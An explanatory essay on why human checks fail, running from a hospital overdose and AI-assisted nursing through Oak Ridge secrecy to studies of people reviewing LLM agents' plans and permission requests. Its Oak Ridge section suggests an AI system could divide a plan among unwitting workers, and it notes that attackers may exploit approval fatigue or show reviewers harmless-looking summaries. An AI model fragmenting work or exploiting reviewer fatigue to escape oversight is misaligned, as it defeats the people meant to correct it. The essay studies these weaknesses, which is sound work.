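The computer warned about the dose, but the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed the warnings. They had reason to expect most warnings to be unimportant. The hospital handled about 350,000 medication orders a month, and pharmacists received pop-up alerts on nearly half of them, according to a passage from Wachter's book that a reader quoted in MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), an online discussion of the case. Doctors received another 17,000 alerts a month.

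An alert that also appears on many harmless orders can be weak evidence of danger. Suppose that alerts appear on every dangerous order and on half of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, an alert then only doubles the odds of danger (1 / 0.5 = 2). If 1 order in 10,000 is dangerous, an order with an alert still has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. A separate warning that appeared only for doses at least ten times the usual amount would be much rarer on harmless orders, and so would be much stronger evidence.

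Other hospitals have the same problem. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues studied large overdose orders at a children's hospital from 2011 to 2013. They report that users of electronic records tend to ignore dosing alerts and that design flaws in the systems cause some of the errors. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. Staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatient orders there generated more than three alerts per drug.

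Overriding a pointless alert is correct, so these rates do not show that staff missed 90% or 95% of errors. But staff who have learned to dismiss alerts can dismiss an important one just as quickly. In the Saudi hospitals, alerts about drug allergies, which can be fatal, were among those that staff most often wrongly overrode.

The UCSF pharmacist also had a specific reason to approve the order, because he had just asked for 160 milligrams and the new order contained the number 160. Wachter said the staff saw that the number was right but missed that the unit was wrong. The pharmacist was supposed to be an independent check on the doctor, but both expected to see 160 because they had agreed on it. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a review of Wachter's book, adds that the hospital's investigation found the satellite pharmacy too busy and prone to distraction. The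 doctor and the pharmacist both had the harmful order on screen, but neither recognised the harm.

#### The robot

The order, for 38½ tablets, then went to a packaging robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot sealed the tablets in barcoded packets, fastened the packets to about six plastic rings and sent them to the boy's floor. Its only role was to carry out the order, and it did so without error.

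Pharmacy technicians handled the packets afterwards, but only to sort them by destination. The pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate (quoted by the technology writer Nicholas Carr on his blog, Rough Type). But the robot could accurately pack an order that was wrong, and without the check, the hospital lost a chance for someone who knew the drug to see the pile of tablets.

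Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed the problem. That seems likely, since they would have had to count out 38 tablets for a dose that looked like an ordinary 160 on the screen. But seeing the tablets did not guarantee that someone would catch the error, because the nurse saw them too and did not catch it.

#### The nurse and the barcode

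The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and thought the dose seemed large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first packet, the computer confirmed the dose, which GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) gives as a whole number, 39 pills. Levitt wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. She unwrapped the pills, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all.

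AHRQ PSNet's *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety* explains that bedside scanning compares the patient and the drug with the order. Scanning can therefore help with errors that nurses make at the last step, which Leape and colleagues found were hardly ever caught, but it cannot detect that the order itself is wrong. Before introducing the scanners, UCSF (2011) announced that nurses would use them to verify that a drug was "the correct dosage for the patient", which is more than a scan can verify.

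The scanner would have confirmed 38½ tablets whether the doctor intended that dose or had chosen the wrong unit. The scan therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have left Levitt as worried as before. It reassured her because it looked like a second opinion. Calling the doctor would have been a much better test, since the doctor would have answered differently if the order was a mistake.

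All three conditions for a catch were at least partly present: the harm was in plain view, Levitt suspected it, and nobody had forbidden her to stop. But she was working on an unfamiliar floor, and a MetaFilter commenter who had read Wachter's account wrote that Levitt feared looking like an idiot if she asked. According to the same thread, she normally worked on a research floor, where unusual doses were common. That experience made the research explanation easier to believe, so the tablets were less of a warning to her.

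Several people in the discussion blamed her. One, who had worked in pharmacies, wrote that nurses learn never to give ten times the usual dose without questioning it, and a newly qualified nurse was certain they would have called the doctor. They may have been right about themselves, but 31 of the 33 people Hofling's team questioned were also sure they would refuse to give an overdose, and 21 of the 22 nurses who received the telephone call did not refuse.

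Soon after midnight the boy complained of numbness and tingling, which grew worse over the next two hours. Staff later called an emergency team, and he survived. The staff discovered the error from his symptoms, after every check on the order had failed.

In another case, described in AHRQ PSNet's *Finding Fault With the Default Alert*, a doctor meant to prescribe phenytoin once a day but did not notice that the computer's default was three times a day. The pharmacy filled the prescription, and the patient took the drug at that rate for two days before his mother saw that he was having trouble walking and called the medical team. She presumably knew less about the drug than the pharmacist did, but she saw its effects on her son.

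Neither case shows that hospitals should go back to paper. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care in New Book* (2015), Wachter says patients are far safer with computers than without them, and recalls how often doctors' handwriting was illegible. He wants hospitals to learn from Boeing, whose engineers spent thousands of hours watching pilots use a new cockpit before releasing it.

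### Nurses with right and wrong AI predictions

The UCSF computer did arithmetic on a doctor's instruction. Hospitals now also use AI systems that make their own judgements about patients, such as how likely someone is to need emergency care. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten real intensive-care cases each, in an experiment described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

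Participants saw a display of each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details, and rated how concerned they were. They worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes that pointed out relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They performed well if they reported high concern for patients who had emergencies and low concern for the others.

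Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If the researchers measured performance as the gap between concern for emergency patients and concern for the others, a fall of 100% would mean that participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall would mean they worried more about the non-emergency patients. Morey and colleagues do report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

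Some of the cases the algorithm got wrong were easy for nurses working without AI. Nurses who saw its misleading predictions lost their advantage on these cases, even though they had the data and skill to correct the algorithm.

Adding explanatory notes to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the data the notes highlighted did not support the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that Rayo attributed this to the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar. The result weakens the case that an AI system can make its plans safe by explaining them, although a less prominent prediction might have made it easier for people to weigh the explanation.

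Morey and colleagues' further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that seeing the prediction changed how they interpreted the patient's data. The researchers do not think that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. Skitka, by contrast, describes people who follow an instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence. In Morey's study that evidence was on the same screen as the prediction, and people who looked at it may have interpreted it in light of the prediction, so looking harder might not have been enough.

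Average results could hide this problem. Suppose that a correct prediction improves nurses' performance by 60% and a misleading one reduces it by 108%, the midpoints of the ranges that Morey and colleagues report. If 95% of predictions are correct, performance improves by about 52% on average (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108). A hospital manager who saw that average might conclude that nurses and AI worked well together, even though the nurses would have done worse with the AI than without it in the 5% of cases where it was wrong. This calculation is only an illustration, because real predictions fall between these extremes.

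Most of the participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced nurses would respond. Morey and colleagues say that years of experience have not reliably predicted who recovers from an AI system's mistakes. The more important difference from ordinary nursing may be that the participants assessed patients from records and could not check on them in person.

### A nurse who refused

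Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, an experienced nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused an instruction because of what he saw when he examined the patient. An elderly woman had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and an AI system issued an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Following the hospital's protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start giving her intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were not working well. He warned that her body might not cope with so much fluid and that it could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart still refused.

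A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart could see the catheter, knew what it meant, and was willing to disobey. The magazine tells the story from Hart's side, and the hospital would not comment, so how much harm he prevented is uncertain. But like the nurses who refused to give too much Valium, he had a specific reason for refusing that anyone in the room could check.

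Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that AI models will never have all the information that staff have, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A trial of the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, supports his view. UC Davis Health tried the device for about a year, and Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than it did. The hospital confirmed that it decided against adopting the BioButton because its alerts offered no clear advantage. Nurses were already watching the sickest patients closely, however, and their advantage over the device might be smaller on a ward with fewer staff.

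Better information does not help nurses who cannot act on it. *American Nurse* reports a union survey of 2,300 nurses in which 69% of those working where AI heavily directs care said that the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it. Nurses with complaints about AI may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, and their certainty does not prove that the algorithm was wrong. Still, a nurse who cannot override a system is not overseeing it, however good their judgement is. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) notes that nurses respond to these systems more than any other profession but have the least part in designing them, so those who will need to override an alert seldom decide how hard it is to do so.

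Hart also needed someone else's help to protect the patient. The charge nurse could have given the same instruction to another nurse who had not seen the catheter, and that nurse might have started the fluids. Preventing that took the doctor, who had the authority to change the order.

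## Oak Ridge workers who did not know what they were making

Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, could refuse an instruction because he knew what the fluids were for and what they might do to his patient. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did difficult work well without knowing that they were helping to build the first atomic bomb. They were working for the Manhattan Project, a secret US government programme. The uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb came from one Oak Ridge plant, Y-12. Almost 22,000 people operated the plant at its peak in August 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant*.

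### Who knew what

Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw Oak Ridge, explained its secrecy in a 1965 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *General Kenneth Nichols’s Interview*. Under a practice known as compartmentalisation, people were told only what they needed to know to do their jobs. This is deliberate task fragmentation, with a ban on workers telling each other what they knew. About 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge and another 40,000 travelled in and out each day, but Nichols said that only key people knew what the site was for. A carpenter might work from the drawings without knowing whether he was building a dormitory or part of a plant.

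New workers at Y-12 learned a cover story during training. In one version, the plant made a catalyst for petrol that would let bombers fly further. Nichols's staff marked the story as classified, so it looked like the real secret. Workers who believed it had less reason to ask what their work was for.

Badges showed how much each person could know. Top physicists and engineers usually wore white ones and knew that the goal was a bomb, while construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and the history of clearance designators* (2014) also describes badges with letters. People with a "D" could talk only to others with a "D", and coloured arm bands showed which areas someone could enter. Security staff listened to some telephone calls and rode the trains to catch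 people talking. The Department of Energy reports that workers who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs and that officials heavily censored letters, though Nichols said Oak Ridge had no such censorship. The Manhattan Project still led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

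Senior scientists faced limits as well. Nichols saw no reason to show Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, how another Oak Ridge plant made its seals. He also thought scientists normally spent half their time keeping up with their field, and he wanted them to spend all their time on their assigned jobs. Some scientists complained that people were making mistakes because they did not know what others were doing. Nichols and other leaders travelled between sites looking for conflicting work, and brought together the people responsible for it. Only a few people, therefore, could notice problems in how the parts fitted together.

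The secret was less closely kept than officials claimed. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who worked at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, calls the idea that hardly anyone knew "ridiculous mythology". But he accepts that ordinary workers were mystified by plants that took in huge quantities of material and seemed to produce nothing. A Y-12 foreman with a crew of fifty women told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he gradually learned what they were working on. Wynona Arrington Butner, an operator who had studied some chemistry, guessed that the product was an element near the bottom of the periodic table. Someone without her training would have made little of the same hints.

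### What the operators watched and adjusted

Uranium is mostly uranium-238, and less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the kind that could fuel the bomb. Y-12 separated the two with machines called calutrons. In the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007), the engineer Theodore Rockwell describes how they worked. Heaters turned uranium salts into vapour, and the machine gave the atoms an electric charge. A powerful magnet then bent their path into a half-circle. The heavier uranium-238 atoms swung slightly wider, so the two kinds landed in different receivers, although many atoms went astray.

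About 10,000 young women ran these machines, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. Many had just left high school. They sat at control panels, watched meters and turned knobs to keep the needles where their instructors had told them to. If they could not bring a needle back, they called for help. Chris Keim, who worked on the calutrons, said that each panel needed its own operator at first, but later one woman could run two, three or four, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

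One operator, Gladys Owens, remembered a man in authority telling her class at the end of training that he could tell them how to do the work but not what they would be doing. He said they would need God's help if the enemy got it first. When Owens returned to Oak Ridge in 2004, she told the local historian Smith that she had never known what she was doing and asked him to show her.

Operators could learn little about the product even from their meters. As the uranium going into the machines became more enriched, engineers added shunts, which divert part of an electric current, so that the women could always aim for the same reading. George Banic, who also worked on the calutrons, recalled that the operators did not know how pure the material was and did not need to. The shunts probably made the job simpler, and there is no sign that their main purpose was secrecy. But a meter that gives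 the same reading at every level of purity provides no evidence of purity. An operator could use it to notice and correct drift in her machine without learning anything about what the plant was making.

Workers could do little about harm even when they saw it. Rockwell describes how a steel plate came too close to a magnet and pinned a man against it. His workmates ran to the boss and asked him to shut the magnet down, but he refused because restarting production would take days and he had heard that the war was killing 300 people an hour. They had to prise the man free with timber, and he was not badly hurt. Nichols said that anyone could leave Oak Ridge at any time, but leaving would not have stopped the magnet or the plant.

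### The contest between the operators and the scientists

The best-known story about the operators comes from Nichols's interview. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the calutron, brought a team of scientists to start up each new unit before the women took it over. Nichols told him the women's units were producing more than the scientists'. Lawrence said his people were not trying, so Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more. Nichols thought this was because a woman whose needle drifted would turn the knob as instructed and go back to her knitting, while a scientist would correct the needle but then wonder why it had moved and fiddle with the controls.

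The evidence for a formal contest is thin. Nichols gave this account about twenty years later and included no output figures. A 2025 retelling, ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project*, also relies on him. The Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing scientists at Berkeley, whereas Nichols describes them working at Oak Ridge. He was also proud of the plant and often impatient with scientists who wanted to experiment, so he was not a neutral witness.

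Rockwell also described the women as skilled, though he does not mention a contest. He recalled that a scientist would sometimes try to improve a machine's settings and make them worse, and the operator would have to fix them. He compared the women to a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old Ford by touch. Nichols thought they did well because they followed instructions, while Rockwell thought they had a better feel for the machine. If Nichols was right, the habit that raised their output would also make them less likely to question a plan, but Rockwell's explanation does not imply this conflict.

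The scientists may also have had the harder job. They ran the newest units, which probably had the most faults, so the difference Nichols first noticed may not have come from a fair comparison. Finding out why a needle moved also takes time away from production, which would lower the score in a contest judged only on output, even if it helps engineers fix the machine.

The women were probably at least as good as the scientists at keeping a calutron running, whether or not the race between them took place. They noticed faults, corrected many of them and called a supervisor about others. But the needle positions they watched could not help them decide whether their country should drop an atomic bomb on a city.

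### Three objections from people who knew

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, so he asked to leave, as *Rotblat Account* describes. The intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The agreed excuse was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

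Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. The project continued without him, and he could not use his reasons to persuade anyone else. He later wrote that some colleagues with similar doubts had stayed to see whether the bomb would work, while others thought it would save American lives or feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

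Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected to the planned use of the bomb. On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of government advisers, had recommended dropping it on Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The seven replied in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), arguing that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to control nuclear weapons internationally and would start an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

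The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and kept its recommendation, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report* article. Its four scientific advisers, who included Oppenheimer and Lawrence, had seen no acceptable alternative to military use. They understood the bomb as well as Franck's group did but reached the opposite conclusion.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the programme and who signed Franck's report, then wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), is dated 3 July and had 59 signatures. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites, Szilard argued that scientists who kept silent would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. He rewrote the petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day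 after the first bomb test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

Sources differ on how many people signed. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the final petition, lists 70 names from Chicago, including Szilard's. Gest counted 67 from Chicago, at least 67 on a separate Oak Ridge petition and 18 on a version dated 13 July, for a total of about 152. The Oak Ridge signers, including Gest, worked at a research laboratory and asked for a demonstration of the bomb before its unrestricted use. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating further at Oak Ridge.

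The petition never reached Truman. Szilard reluctantly sent it through official channels, and it passed through Nichols and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, before reaching the secretary of war's office on 1 August. Officials there filed it because, according to a 1946 memorandum, the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to express their views through the committee's advisers. The government kept the petition secret until 1958. Dannen found later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates when their jobs ended. He infers that officials used the lists to punish the signers, which is plausible but unproven.

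The people who objected to the plan had to rely on Nichols, one of its managers, to describe their views. His covering letter claimed that the better-informed scientists supported the existing plans. It cited a poll at Chicago in which 15% wanted the most effective military use and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols later added these figures and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. U.S. News & World Report counted the same 46% among the 72% who wanted a demonstration, in Japan or the United States, before full use.

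The signers recognised the harm but could not stop the bomb's use. They did not ask colleagues to stop work, and by mid-July a strike would probably have been too late to affect the first bombs. Gest had helped prepare radioactive barium for tests at Los Alamos. He later received a certificate, dated the day of the Hiroshima bombing, thanking him for work essential to producing the bomb.

### Secrecy, consent and responsibility

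The operators might have agreed to the work if they had known its purpose. Ruth Huddleston, one of the women at Y-12, was happy when the war ended because her boyfriend could come home from Germany. She later said that her part in so many deaths bothered her, but that more people would probably have died without the bomb. Historians still argue about whether using the bomb was justified, so the operators' work is not a missed error like an overdose of antibiotics. Telling the operators would have let each woman decide for herself, though it probably would not have led to mass refusals, since most of the scientists who knew the purpose carried on.

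The war also made the secrecy unusually easy to maintain. The workers knew they were keeping a secret from an enemy, and many had relatives in the fighting. Nichols thought nobody could hide such a large project in peacetime, and that nobody should be allowed to. But an AI system could divide up a much smaller plan without guards or badges, for instance by giving separate tasks to strangers in an online labour market.

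The Manhattan Project also had human planners who understood the whole project and could answer for it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, publicly accepted ultimate responsibility for recommending the bomb's use to Truman. The operators trusted officials of their own government, even if they did not know what those officials intended. If an AI system wrote a plan and divided the work in the same way, there might be no person who understood what all of it was for.

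## People stepping through plans written by a language model

Unlike the operators at Oak Ridge, who could see their own dials but not the plan behind them, someone who uses an AI agent as a personal assistant may see the whole plan before anything happens. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how well people use that opportunity. They gave 248 people an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and asked them to use it for six everyday tasks.

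The assistant carried out the actions itself in a simulation, so the participants were closer to overseers than to executors. They had a written plan and, in some groups, a description of each action before it happened, but no patient to examine or pile of tablets to look at. A person who receives instructions from an AI system may have little more information than that.

### Two stages and six tasks

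In the planning stage, the assistant wrote a numbered plan with main steps and sub-steps. About half the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and the others had to accept the plan as it was. In the execution stage, the assistant turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight. About half the participants saw each action first and could approve it, give feedback or choose a different one. For the rest, the assistant ran every action automatically. These two splits produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

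Nine people in a pilot study rated how risky it would be to rely on the assistant for each of ten tasks. Using these ratings, He and colleagues chose three tasks from the riskier half and three from the safer half. They scored the assistant's plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the plan covered the whole request with every necessary detail. The last four columns show how often each group got a correct result.

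| Task | Perceived risk | Original plan's score | No user control | Users edited plan | Users checked actions | Users did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | High | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | High | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | High | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Low | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
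| Book return flights | Low | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but control over the plan or the actions made a clear difference in some tasks. Every high-risk task had a flawed plan and every low-risk task had a good one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

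### How the assistant lost a currency trade

In the currency task, the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Step 1 of its plan was to log in to the account. Step 2 was to make the currency trades, with sub-steps that gave the right currencies and amounts for both. A bank clerk with this plan would have made both trades. But the assistant could take only one action for each main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and finished without selling the dollars.

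Participants could fix the plan by splitting step 2 into two steps. The editing screen had a button for this, and a tutorial had explained that each main step must contain only one action. Yet only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got a correct result. The rule was easy to forget because the plan made sense when read as ordinary English.

Checking each action did not help, because the plan left out the sale. Participants saw a correct login and a correct purchase, and those who realised the sale was missing could not go back and add it to the plan.

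In the two groups that could not edit the plan, 89% and 80% of participants said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. At the execution stage, 52% and 56% trusted the outcome, which was wrong every time. Many people seem to have become suspicious once they saw what the assistant did, but they could not repair the plan.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people into trusting the assistant. The currency task supports this well, but the credit card task is weaker evidence. About 79% of the group with no control trusted the credit card plan, and the study counted all of them as misjudging it because it lacked a step. But participants had been asked whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the assistant produced a correct result for 78% of that group.

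### When editing made a good plan worse

Participants who could edit the currency plan raised its average score from 2.0 to about 2.35. But editing lowered the average scores of all three good plans and the television repair plan. Editing did the most harm in the alarm task, which asked for an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, with Thursday's moved to 8:00 in the evening. The original plan was correct. Without editing, 95% of participants got the right result if the assistant acted automatically and 89% if they checked its actions. With editing, those figures fell to 75% and 82%.

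The edits seem to have caused the damage. When He and colleagues excluded cases where editing had lowered the plan's score, the success rates for the alarm task returned to 94% and 88%.

Whether people should edit plans therefore depends partly on how often the plans are wrong. Averaged across the groups, letting people edit raised success on the currency task by about 12 percentage points and lowered it on the alarm task by about 14. If every flawed plan were like the currency plan and every good one like the alarm plan, editing would increase the number of correct results only if more than about 54% of plans were flawed. This is a rough illustration from the two most extreme tasks. It also treats a missed alarm as being as bad as a missed currency trade, though a bank might accept many spoiled alarms to prevent one wrong payment.

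Editing also made people less confident in the plans, and they reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Despite their lower confidence, participants who could edit were no better at telling good plans from flawed ones, and on the alarm task they were significantly worse. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

### What checking each action added

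Unlike the plan for the currency task, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant went wrong while carrying it out. The plan included asking the user to choose between itineraries. When acting automatically, the assistant usually picked one itself, and its choice did not match the request. Checking the actions let participants correct this, and success rose from 6% to 23% among those who could not edit the plan and from 3% to 22% among those who could. This was the only task in which checking actions significantly improved the outcome, though most participants still got the wrong result.

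Reading the plan carefully could not have revealed the wrong itinerary, because the assistant had not chosen it yet. In the experiment, the assistant had a top-scoring plan 717 times and still produced a wrong result in 235 of those cases. In about half of these failures, it filled in a detail incorrectly, and in most of the others it failed to produce a usable action.

Reading a plan in advance gives people a chance to notice a missing step or two steps that are dangerous together. If they instead check each action as it comes, they see details such as the actual account number or itinerary, but only one piece at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of approval screens that focuses on the danger that an action allowed by itself may complete a forbidden sequence. The conventional screen in that study omits the action's details, the rules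 that apply and what the agent has already done, so its user has little information for judging the action.

The participants in He and colleagues' study had little to lose. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and earned about £8 an hour plus 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result. People would probably check more carefully if the assistant were trading their own money. The tasks were also short, and the whole session was meant to take about half an hour.

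The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which much more capable models have since replaced, so the exact success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. Better models write fewer flawed plans, so people who edit the plans have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. People may also be more likely to miss the remaining errors, since pilots and students in the cockpit experiments tended to stop checking automation that was usually right.

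### Developers who check the plan instead of the work

Software developers already oversee AI agents every day on work that matters to them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them experienced programmers. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits on the agents, drafted plans with them and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) also found that agents at the time typically ran from start to finish and users inspected only the result.

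Reviewing code someone else wrote is slow, and an agent can produce a lot of it. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size because the agent had written the code and they were unfamiliar with it. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, it may also change other parts, so the developer has to review everything again.

Many of the developers therefore used shortcuts. Five relied on the agent's plan when they reviewed its work, which Dhanorkar and colleagues describe as treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent did. One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. The same developer said that only the end result mattered, so they may have checked more than the plan. But anyone who relies on the plan alone would miss errors like the wrong itinerary for Japan.

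Others accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed it for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they lacked expertise. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they didn't know Go well enough to judge it. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents, like two human checkers, may miss the same errors.

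Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these developers' shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy when an agent produces more than anyone can read. Most of the tasks were also small enough for a quick look to be reasonable. Some developers were much stricter when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would later depend on that developer to know exactly how the code behaved.

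### Approving one command after another

Many agents also ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who approve many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

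As with the hospital alerts, a high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. It is more useful to know how many dangerous commands people catch, which Anthropic measured in an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

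Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it was.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version had missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and Anthropic warned that it could not replace careful human review of high-stakes work.

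Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some developers probably rejected a plan because they wanted a different design, not because they had found anything dangerous. Even so, people seem much more willing to object to a plan than to the individual commands that carry it out.

Many users disabled the permission requests that let them stop the agent at each step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run almost any command without approval.

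The AI search company Perplexity also identifies approval fatigue as a core weakness of its agents' safeguards, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Giving people more to read may not help them catch errors. In three user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. A redesigned display increased their confidence more than their accuracy, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). That paper also cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the method affected how many problematic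 actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Does overseeing AI erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because prolonged use of AI agents tires reviewers and erodes their skills. A tired reviewer can recover after a break, but one who has forgotten how to do the work may not notice an error even when rested.

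The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: as a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what it is doing, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris examined how people perform after automation has left them out of the work.

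Mitchell and colleagues cite two more recent studies of AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors became worse at colonoscopies after getting used to AI help. They observed doctors at several centres rather than running an experiment, so something other than AI could have caused any change in performance. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity while people wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. Those writers might have been doing less of the work at the time, so the finding does not establish that they had lost a skill.

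None of the four studies followed people who spent months overseeing AI agents, so the evidence for the strongest part of the argument is indirect. Evidence about how developers behave now is more direct but comes from very few people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers rely mostly on fast, habitual thinking when they use coding agents, and cite two studies. The first, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, consisted of 17 interviews. Passi co-wrote both that study and the new paper. In the second, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

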